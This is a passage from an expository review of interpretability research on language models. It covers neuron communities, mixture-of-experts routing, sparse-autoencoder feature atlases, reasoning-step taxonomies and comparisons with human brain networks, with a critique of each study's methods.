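In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped components larger than neurons in Llama 2 and two of its variants, and tested the grouping by intervening in the model. They linked the components to datasets by pruning the models, and linked the datasets to a human list of cognitive skills. They then searched the resulting network for communities, which are groups with unusually strong links. The communities of skills did not match psychological categories such as memory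 and language.

They then retrained only the components in a community associated with certain skills. This changed the model's parameters more than retraining an equally large random set did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Retraining the whole model worked best. These results count against the idea that a skill can be improved by adjusting one part of the model. However, the method still uses some human labels, and the parts of a model that can usefully learn something new may differ from the parts that do its existing work.

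A much finer grouping has done better. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their influence on its predictions. They used ten million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each passage, they estimated a neuron's influence on the token that the model considered most likely to come next as

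influence = | h × (∂ log p / ∂h) |

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron, so the product approximates what would happen if someone set the neuron to zero.

In one study, researchers kept the five most influential neurons in each layer for each passage. They linked two neurons if both were on these lists for the same passages far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The Leiden algorithm then found groups of densely linked neurons at six resolutions, and the researchers kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

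They tested the groups on another ten million passages. A group counted as necessary if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction. It counted as sufficient if the prediction held when they kept the group and removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. They also checked that removing all the neurons in those layers changed the prediction, since otherwise any group would count as sufficient.

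One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The six neurons are in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. When they removed the six neurons, the median divergence was 4.99. When they instead removed every neuron in those layers except these six and four others that are influential on a large share of all passages, it was only 0.053.

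Removing any one of the six neurons in the group had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would probably have missed the group.

Thousands of groups passed the tests on some passages. At least one group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 per cent of the test passages, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The figure for at least 12 layers was 3.3 per cent. A language model sorted some of the groups into eight classes the researchers had written. Of these groups, 42.3 per cent were for common phrases, such as "each other", 19.5 per cent were for suppressing particular tokens, and only 3.7 per cent were for retrieval and computation, including arithmetic.

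These groups have much better causal support than the modules found by Yu and colleagues, but they describe the model at a much finer scale. A group that completes "each other" would be a tiny entry in any list of capabilities. Programming may draw on thousands of small groups rather than one compact group of its own. The method might also have missed larger mechanisms, since it analyzes only the last token of each passage and, at any one resolution, puts a neuron in only one group. Shilov and colleagues point out that failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists.

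Their search also relied partly on prior expectations, because they added 500,000 passages chosen to bring out behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. This makes it less surprising that the method found such behaviours, although the main test passages did not include these additions.

### Models that are already divided

Mixture-of-experts language models divide neurons into groups by design. Each layer has many parallel networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If each expert handled one subject, researchers could read a taxonomy directly from the router's selections.

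Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) tested whether each expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, specializes in one subject. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert that specialized in one subject should have all 20 features in the same cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 clusters, so each expert's features were somewhat related in theme but closer to random than to a single subject.

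Lasy and colleagues suggest that training may cause this. Developers usually penalise a model for sending too many tokens to the same experts. If a batch of training text is mostly about one subject, the router has to spread that subject over many experts. The penalty resembles Yu and colleagues' balance score, which favoured equal groups, but it affects how the model develops rather than how it is analysed. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues more generally that without an explicit training objective, there is no reason to expect the router's distinctions to match human ones.

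Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing subjects in advance. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) defines them by running k-means clustering on the model's numerical representations of the tokens it can produce. Increasing k, the number of clusters, narrows the subjects from broad ones such as biology to ones as specific as bees and honey. *EMO* (2026) instead changes the training, restricting all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts. This encourages groups of experts to specialise without document labels, but the groups then depend partly on how people divide text into documents.

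In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, the largest model in this group of studies, with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. They specified six families of experts in advance, each tied to a language or capability, and tested them by ablation. Only the Arabic family still qualified as a selective module on an independent set of texts with a strict statistical threshold. Under a more permissive rule, also specified in advance, three of the six qualified. Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009.

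The result of an ablation test can therefore depend on the texts and the threshold. Shilov and colleagues also had to choose cut-offs for necessity and sufficiency, so their figure of 10.3 per cent depends on those choices as well as on the model. The result for the six neurons that respond to "an" is less sensitive to the choice of cut-offs, because the effects of removing and keeping them were both far from those values.

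## What appears when sparse features are clustered into an atlas?

Sparse-autoencoder features are usually easier to name than neurons, so groups of features should be easier to name than groups of neurons. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) clustered the features of three language models, following the steps neuroscientists use to make brain atlases. They call the clusters parcels, the usual word for regions in a map of the cortex.

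### From benchmarks to parcels

Sun and colleagues first collected 5,683 papers about language models from major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They extracted the names of abilities and the benchmarks used to test them, then merged overlapping names. This left 45 capabilities, including causal reasoning, code generation and ethical reasoning. The clustering algorithm never received these names, but its texts came from the benchmarks.

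Sun and colleagues studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each model questions together with their answers, recorded feature activations on the answers, and averaged them over each sentence. The features came from autoencoders that other researchers had trained. For the smaller Gemma model, these have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, about 426,000 in total. A feature's response profile is its average activation on each sentence.

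They then discarded features that were rarely active and features that responded to nearly everything. In the Gemma models, a feature had to be active on more than 3 per cent of sentences. It also needed a high selectivity index,

G = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²)

where x is the feature's activation. A feature with an activation of 1 on every sentence has G = 0. A feature with an activation of 1 on 5 per cent of sentences and 0 on the rest has G = 1 − 0.05²/0.05 = 0.95. In the smaller Gemma model, Sun and colleagues kept the more selective half.

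The two filters may leave very narrow abilities and general-purpose operations out of the atlas, however important they are to the model. A feature that helps with only one small benchmark could fail the 3 per cent rule, and one that helps with almost every task could fail the selectivity rule.

The clustering works like k-means, except that it prefers to put features from nearby layers together. After compressing the profiles, the algorithm assigns each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost:

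cost = 1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01 × d

Here z is the feature's compressed profile, μ is the parcel's average profile, cos(z, μ) is their similarity, and d is the average number of layers between the feature and the parcel's members. Suppose a feature in layer 12 has a similarity of 0.70 to a parcel whose members are all in layer 12, and of 0.78 to one whose members are all in layer 22. The formula gives 0.30 for the first parcel and 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32 for the second, so the feature joins the first, which is less similar but closer.

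To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 up to 300 and scored each one. The gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in data without clusters, made up 40 per cent of the score. The rest came from a language model's ratings of the parcels' descriptions, 30 per cent for their quality and 30 per cent for how little they overlapped. The score was highest at 270 parcels for both Gemma models and at 240 for Llama. Since most of the score depends on descriptions, 270 may reflect how finely a language model can describe the parcels more than how many natural groups exist. Sun and colleagues accept that these ratings don't validate the atlas, and say they used them only to choose a level of detail.

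They also repeated the clustering with 16 combinations of settings. The average similarity between two results was 0.786, where 1 means identical parcels. Running the algorithm for longer made almost no difference, but changing the amount of compression had a larger effect. Results that kept 85 and 90 per cent of the variation in the profiles were practically identical, but their similarity to results at 80 per cent, the level specified for the atlas, was about 0.725. These checks all used the same autoencoders and benchmarks, so they don't show whether new ones would give the same parcels.

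### Names, capabilities and layers

An open language model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, named each parcel. It received keywords, the mix of benchmarks that activated the parcel, and 50 of the most strongly activating examples. The names include "Country Identification", "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation". Three people checked 60 of the descriptions against the examples. By majority vote, they accepted 52 and partly accepted another four. So the descriptions usually fit the texts that activate a parcel most strongly, but this doesn't show that they fit the many texts that activate it weakly.

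Sun and colleagues then linked parcels to capabilities by three kinds of evidence. They measured how active each parcel was on a capability's benchmarks. They also strengthened or suppressed the parcel and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Finally, they compared the wording of the parcel's description with the wording of the capability's definition. For capability c and parcel p, the link is

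M(c, p) = ½ z(R) + ½ z(Q)

where R gives equal weight to activation and intervention, Q is the similarity of the two texts, and z puts both on the same scale. The similarity of two descriptions therefore counts as much as everything measured inside the model.

It is the only thing that can distinguish some capabilities from one another. In the published list, few-shot learning, contextual learning and knowledge learning all have the same single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so their values of R must be identical for every parcel. Poldrack's 2009 analysis of eight tasks had the same problem.

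In the last step, the researchers sorted the capabilities into four layers: perception, representation, abstraction and application. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning objectives by difficulty, inspired this scheme. "Attention" is in the perception layer, code generation in representation, causal reasoning in abstraction and ethical reasoning in application. Sun and colleagues assigned each capability to a layer based on its definition and then reviewed the assignments, so the hierarchy isn't a result of the clustering. Code generation is one layer below common-sense reasoning, but that doesn't show it is a more basic ability.

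### How well do the parcels hold up?

The simplest check compared the ten texts that most activated each parcel. In the smaller Gemma model, the average similarity was 0.638 between texts from the same parcel and 0.433 between texts from different parcels. The reported test statistic, 36,585, is the highest possible for 270 parcels, which means the difference was in the same direction for every parcel. The corresponding averages were 0.551 and 0.421 in the larger Gemma model, and 0.628 and 0.434 in Llama.

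This shows that each parcel responds to similar texts, but not that its features work together. Texts from one benchmark tend to resemble each other in format and subject, so a parcel that responds to the style of one benchmark would also pass. Comparing texts from the same benchmark would have been more informative.

Predicting activity on new data is a harder test. Language models read the parcels' descriptions and estimated which parcels would be active for texts from 40 held-out datasets. In the smaller Gemma model, these predictions were better than those based on randomly formed groups, neurons or keywords alone. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.210 in the larger Gemma model and 0.270 in Llama, compared with 0.150 and 0.170 for the best alternatives. The descriptions therefore contain information about when parcels are active, but a correlation of 0.270 accounts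 for only about 7 per cent of the variation in activity.

To compare models, Sun and colleagues matched parcels by their descriptions and tested whether activity in one predicted activity in the other. Predictions were substantially better for matched parcels than for random pairs. People who examined 100 matched pairs from the two Gemma models judged 53 to have identical functions, 24 partly similar ones and 21 different ones. This is some of the best evidence for the atlas, because the two models have different parameters and Sun and colleagues clustered their features separately. However, the models come from the same developer, and the texts came from the same collection of benchmarks.

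The intervention results look strong but are harder to interpret. In Llama, suppressing the parcel most closely linked to a capability reduced the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens by 1.082, while suppressing an unrelated parcel reduced it by 0.172. A typical token therefore kept about 34 per cent of its original probability in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. In the larger Gemma model, it kept about 90 and 97 per cent.

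However, Sun and colleagues had already used the effects of such interventions to decide which parcels to link to which capabilities. Their suppression also went further than ablation, because they subtracted each feature at its highest recorded activation even when it was inactive. Since they had selected linked parcels partly for high activity, suppressing a linked parcel may have disturbed the model more than suppressing an unrelated one. An unrelated parcel that required an equally large subtraction would have been a better control.

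The evidence for the four layers is weaker still. Parcels in the first three layers had descriptions closer to their own layer's definition than to the others, but they had been assigned to those layers partly by similarity of wording. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Models that were also trained to look up single facts became better at combining two facts than models given the same amount of extra training on combining. This supports the idea that reasoning builds on retrieval, but the experiment didn't involve parcels.

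The parcels have practical uses. A classifier based on them detected false answers better than the alternatives tested, with an average area under the curve of 0.681 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.840 in the larger one. Adjusting a few parcels raised the smaller model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3 to 98.6 per cent, but raised Llama's only from 72.4 to 79.8 per cent. Parcel activity also predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories slightly better than the model's ordinary activations did, with a correlation of 0.407 compared with 0.367.

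### A taxonomy of reasoning steps

Sun and colleagues needed a separate clustering step because their autoencoders had so many features. An autoencoder with only a handful of features can do the clustering itself. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used such an autoencoder in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to classify the steps taken by "thinking" models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

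Venhoff and colleagues averaged a thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning. They trained autoencoders with 5 to 50 features to reconstruct these averages, allowing only a few features to be active per sentence. With so few features, each has to capture something that many sentences share. For each feature, they had a language model read 100 of the sentences that most activated it and 100 random sentences from the same group, and describe the sentences' role in the reasoning. The intended categories are operations such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

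To choose the number of categories, they scored each taxonomy on three measures:

- Consistency is how accurately a language model can sort sentences into the categories from their descriptions.
- Completeness is how confident it is when it does so.
- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that it considers clearly different.

The average score across nine thinking models improved little beyond 10 to 20 categories, and the selected taxonomies had 5 to 15. In a check of the language model's category descriptions for one thinking model, 14 of 15 matched labels written by people.

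They then tested whether the categories could make a base model, the ordinary language model from which a thinking model was trained, reason like the thinking model. For each category, they trained a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The combined system chooses each token as follows:

1. The base model and the thinking model both predict the next token. If they agree, the system uses that token.
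2. If they disagree, the small autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations and selects the most active category.
3. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured what share of the difference in accuracy this recovers:

recovery = (combined − base) / (thinking − base)

If the base model solved 40 per cent of problems, the thinking model 80 per cent and the combination 70 per cent, the combination would recover 75 per cent of the gap. On three sets of mathematics problems, average recovery was about 76 per cent for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The system steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Average recovery was 11 per cent for the four distilled models, which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Among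 these, recovery was essentially zero for the two smallest and about 15 to 20 per cent for the two largest.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation gives it new ones. The distilled models' taxonomies scored about as well on the three measures as those of the other models, yet their categories hardly helped the base models. So a set of categories can be distinct, easy to name and easy to apply without letting researchers produce the behaviour in another model.

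The 76 per cent recovery also reflects several factors at once. The thinking model determines when to steer and which category to use, and the vectors were trained to make the base model predict the thinking model's tokens. Comparing this taxonomy with an equally large set of arbitrary categories, using the same training and timing, would show how much of the recovery depends on the taxonomy itself.

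### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

The quality of an atlas depends on the features it is built from. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only the random starting point. In large autoencoders, only about 30 per cent of the features matched between runs, according to Venhoff and colleagues, who cite the result. If most of the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting point, a single feature is a poor candidate for an entry in a taxonomy.

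Venhoff and colleagues repeated the test on one of their own autoencoders, which had 15 features. They trained it five times, paired the features from every two runs as closely as possible, and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between its directions was above 0.7. On average, 93.3 per cent of the pairs matched, or 14 out of 15. This suggests that small autoencoders learn similar features each time they are trained, although the test covered only one layer of one model. It is weak evidence that the autoencoders used for the parcels, which have thousands of features in every layer, are as consistent.

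Clustering might still help, because groups of features can be more stable than the features themselves. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for dogs, and another has separate features for puppies and hunting dogs. The two lists don't match, but all three features could end up in a parcel about animals. The matches between the two Gemma models are encouraging, but a direct test would be to train two autoencoders on the same model, cluster each set of features and compare the parcels.

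Leask and colleagues raised a difficulty beyond random variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), arguing that there is no single correct list of features to converge on. Larger autoencoders contain information that smaller ones miss, but many of their features can be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposes into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Researchers therefore have to choose an autoencoder size, and that choice affects the units before they choose the number of parcels.

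Larger autoencoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A related problem is absorption. An autoencoder might have one feature for tennis and another for tennis rackets, and both should be active when a racket appears. But training penalises active features, so the racket feature may learn to represent tennis as well, while the tennis feature stays off. The tennis feature then has gaps in its response profile where the racket feature is active, so an algorithm that groups features by their profiles could separate the two even though their meanings are closely related. Averaging over whole sentences, as Sun and colleagues did, probably reduces the problem, because other words in the sentence may still activate the broad feature.

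### Reasoning or the words that go with it?

Even a stable feature may not represent what its name suggests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many supposed reasoning features respond to phrases common in written reasoning, such as "wait" or "let's break down".

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations during reasoning contain a fixed part, caused by a recurring word, and a varied part that differs each time the model reasons. Features are often kept sparse by penalising the sum of their strengths. In the simplest case, this reduces every strength by the same amount and sets any strength smaller than that amount to zero. If the fixed part has a strength of 1 and the varied part consists of 100 directions with a strength of 0.1 each, the two parts have the same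 total energy, since 100 × 0.1² = 1². A reduction of 0.15 leaves the fixed part with a strength of 0.85 and removes the varied part. Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, not as a proof about real autoencoders.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. This significantly increased the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination, but some of these effects were small. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of the features.

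Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, up to ten rounds to write counterexamples for each feature. It tried to write text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that it barely activated the feature. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

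This test was very strict because Gemini was searching for exceptions, so a feature could respond correctly to nearly all naturally occurring text and still fail. But the test shows that comparing reasoning text with web text is a poor way to find reasoning features, since the two also differ in style. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features, and allow that a model may spread its reasoning over many of them.

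A group of features could therefore represent reasoning even if no single member does. Grouping doesn't remove the problem with wording, though, because features that respond to similar phrases will also have similar profiles. One parcel found by Sun and colleagues is named "Contradiction Analysis", but its published description also mentions negative words such as "not". People who compared the name with the most activating examples could easily have approved it even if the parcel only detects negation.

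The steering experiment by Venhoff and colleagues looks like a better answer, because their categories changed what a model could do. But Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple changes of wording can improve scores on reasoning benchmarks. A vector that makes the base model write "wait" at the right moment might raise its accuracy because the word prompts it to check its work. The category would then be useful, but it would describe a cue for checking rather than the checking itself. Paraphrasing the sentences in each category, as Ma and colleagues did for single features, would help to distinguish the cue from the checking.

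### Testing features by what they do

If features were natural units for concepts, a few of them should be enough to recognise a concept, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each question, they picked the most promising of five standard methods, then picked again with classifiers based on autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature-based classifier for 14 of the questions, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these classifiers did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. Ordinary classifiers did better than feature-based ones when some labels were wrong.

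This counts against the idea that features isolate concepts better than a model's ordinary activations do. It is weaker evidence against clustering, because a group of features may be informative even if the individual features are not. For example, the parcels detected false answers better than a classifier on ordinary activations did.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, criticise the usual way of naming features for another reason. The texts that activate a feature show when it is active, but not how it changes the model's output. Liu and Deng calculated directly from the model's parameters which tokens each feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in the larger Gemma 2 model promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and other words about cold. They counted a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and meaning,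 and if its influence was concentrated on few tokens.

About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models passed, but this share depends heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a single layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. Their causal test is more convincing. They switched off semantic features and compared each with a non-semantic feature of matched size active at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, switching off the semantic feature had the larger effect on the token it was expected to promote. The median change in that token's score ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.2 if nothing else changes.

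So some features have the effects their connections suggest. But making words about cold more likely is a very small part of any capability. A feature that fails the test may still be important, for example because it changes which earlier words the next layer attends to. A person might be unable to interpret such a feature from the texts that activate it.

The test results also varied by layer. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent set of output tokens, while more than half did in the final layer. Many early features responded to particular input tokens. An atlas that combines layers can therefore put a feature that responds to a word in the same parcel as one that promotes it, since both are active on the same sentences. The layer term in Sun and colleagues' method makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

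### Do features form a hierarchy?

Splitting and absorption would matter less if researchers could recover the relations between broad and narrow features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested whether this is possible in models that process images, so their results may not carry over to text. They linked a broad feature to a narrow one if the broad feature was nearly always active when the narrow one was. They then checked, among other things, whether the broad feature was more general, whether the narrow features under it resembled each other, and whether their strengths rose and fell together.

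They compared an ordinary autoencoder with several designs that encourage structure. Two of these are "Matryoshka" autoencoders, after the Russian nesting dolls. One has to reconstruct the image with a small part of its feature list, then with larger parts. The other has to reconstruct it with few active features, then with more. A further design has a two-level hierarchy built in. These are the average results for one image model:

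| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested lists | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

The ordinary autoencoder already produced sensible groups, but its hierarchy covered only about a third of its features and was mostly two levels deep. The Matryoshka design with nested activity limits did best overall. It was the only one with a substantial third level, and its broad features were more often active alongside their narrower ones. The design with a built-in hierarchy forced broad and narrow features to be active together, but many of the supposedly narrow features were more general than the ones above them or had no clear meaning.

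Better training methods can therefore reduce absorption, but none removed it. Grandien and colleagues describe a milder form, in which the broad feature stays on but weakens as the narrow one strengthens. They suggest that researchers may have to accept less sparse features to get consistent hierarchies. Those features would be harder to interpret, because sparsity is much of what makes features readable.

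The best hierarchies also show how much the groupings depend on the data. One group combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because the image model learned from captions in which all of them can be "pools". Another put birds above chickens, and chickens above roosters, hens and eggs, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow both kinds of link, since they count a tennis racket as a more specific aspect of tennis. Building an ontology would still require someone to sort these links into "kind of", "part of" and mere association, because how often two features are active together isn't enough to tell them apart.

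## Do language model circuits divide along the same lines as human brain networks?

Researchers can also start from networks that neuroscientists have found in the brain and test whether language models have similar divisions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with four networks:

- The language network responds to sentences, whether people hear or read them.
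- The multiple demand network is active in many kinds of difficult task, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code.
- The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or feel.
- The intuitive physics network is active when people predict how objects will behave.

They concluded that large models have much the same four divisions. The evidence is good for the tasks they chose, but the divisions are sharp only among each task's most influential neurons.

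### Borrowing the neuroscientist's localizer

Neuroscientists find these networks with a localizer, a standard comparison of brain activity under two conditions, run on each person. For language, they subtract activity on lists of non-words from activity on sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1 per cent of units with the largest difference in activation between the two. Each unit was one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next, not a neuron inside the layer.

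Setting these language units to zero made all ten models tested much worse at language tasks, while removing random units had little effect. A model missing random units still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but one missing its language units mostly repeated the word "fool".

The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find multiple demand units, and stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs to find theory of mind units. They found specialised multiple demand units in only three of ten models and theory of mind units in four.

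Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated this part with 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) and got worse results. Removing the most active units did no more damage than removing random ones. Removing units selected with the arithmetic contrast even harmed theory of mind more than removing units selected for theory of mind. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports units for all three contrasts in a model designed to arrange its units in a map, though the result for theory of mind was the weakest. But as Han and colleagues point out, that study didn't test whether the three sets overlap or what happens when they are removed.

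A localizer selects units by how active they are, which is a poor guide to what they do. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, add that a few units in most models have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest of their layer. A localizer is likely to select these units, and even rounding their values can ruin a model. The damage AlKhamissi and colleagues observed might therefore have little to do with language. But outliers don't so easily explain their finding that the selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or code, much as the human language network does.

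### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "86 + 15 =" should lead to 101 and "86 + 16 =" to 102. To find a neuron's effect, a researcher could run the model on the first problem, give that neuron the activation it has on the second, and measure how much more likely 102 becomes relative to 101. Repeating this for each of more than a million neurons would take far too long.

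Attribution patching approximates the result for every neuron at once:

attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × ∂L/∂z

Here z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and L is the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102. The derivative measures how sensitive L is to the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is 1.5 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and the derivative is 0.4. The neuron's attribution is then 0.4, so replacing its first activation with its second should reduce L by about 0.4. If the derivative were 0, the attribution would also be 0, because the neuron's activation would differ between the problems without affecting the answer.

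A neuron that is equally active on both problems also gets 0, however important it is to solving them. Like a contrast in brain imaging, a minimal pair cancels out whatever its two versions share. This method may therefore miss neurons that help with every problem, which would make tasks look more separate than they are. Shilov and colleagues' influence measure avoids this problem because it compares each activation with zero.

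Han and colleagues measured attribution just before the answer, summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs for a task, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for at least one.

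### Four domains in six models

Eight of the 46 tasks were language tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plurals of invented words. Another 20 were formal reasoning tasks: nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in code and algorithms. There were also nine physical tasks, such as deciding whether an object floats, and nine social tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used a task only if the model got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

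Average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. Since all the lists for a model are equally long, two tasks shared about 23 per cent of their neurons if they were in the same domain and about 6 per cent if they were not. Two random lists would share only about 0.1 per cent, so even tasks in different domains have far more neurons in common than chance would produce.

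Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of neurons selected for another task with the activations those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within (%) | Overlap with others (%) | Loss on own domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
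|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall averages because it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Some of its tasks are almost duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If every domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, still a large difference. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in losses was not statistically significant.

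Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, while without its physical reasoning neurons it wrote good sentences with wrong conclusions. These errors are much closer to the effects of localised brain damage than the gibberish AlKhamissi and colleagues got, although this is only one example.

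### Recovering the domains by clustering

To check the domains without using their names, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap and compared the result with the four domains. One way to compare two groupings is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of tasks on which they agree, either by putting both tasks together or by keeping them apart. Unrelated groupings can agree on many pairs by chance, so the adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

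adjusted index = (agreement − expected) / (1 − expected)

The agreement score is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The clusters scored 0.78. With 46 tasks in domains of these sizes, a random grouping into clusters of the same sizes would agree with the domains on about 60 per cent of pairs of tasks, so a score of 0.78 would correspond to agreement on about 91 per cent.

Han and colleagues set the algorithm to produce four clusters, so the clustering doesn't show that there are four domains. The clusters could still have differed from their scheme, for instance by grouping code with language, or by splitting arithmetic from logic and merging physical with social reasoning.

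### Shared words or shared reasoning?

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. A model might therefore produce the same clusters by detecting the subject of a problem, without reasoning about the problem itself.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by how similar their texts were. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of whole sentences as numbers, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Counts of shared words gave 0.12, and one model's own representations of the input words gave 0.04, all far below the neurons' 0.78. In a regression, two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict. But this effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence embeddings than for any of the simpler measures, so similar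 meaning probably explains part of the pattern.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right in 77 per cent of language pairs, but in only 3 to 9 per cent of reasoning pairs, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The method therefore doesn't produce four domains from every model that reads these texts. This result is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation, since GPT-2 presumably also represents the subject of a text less well than a larger model does.

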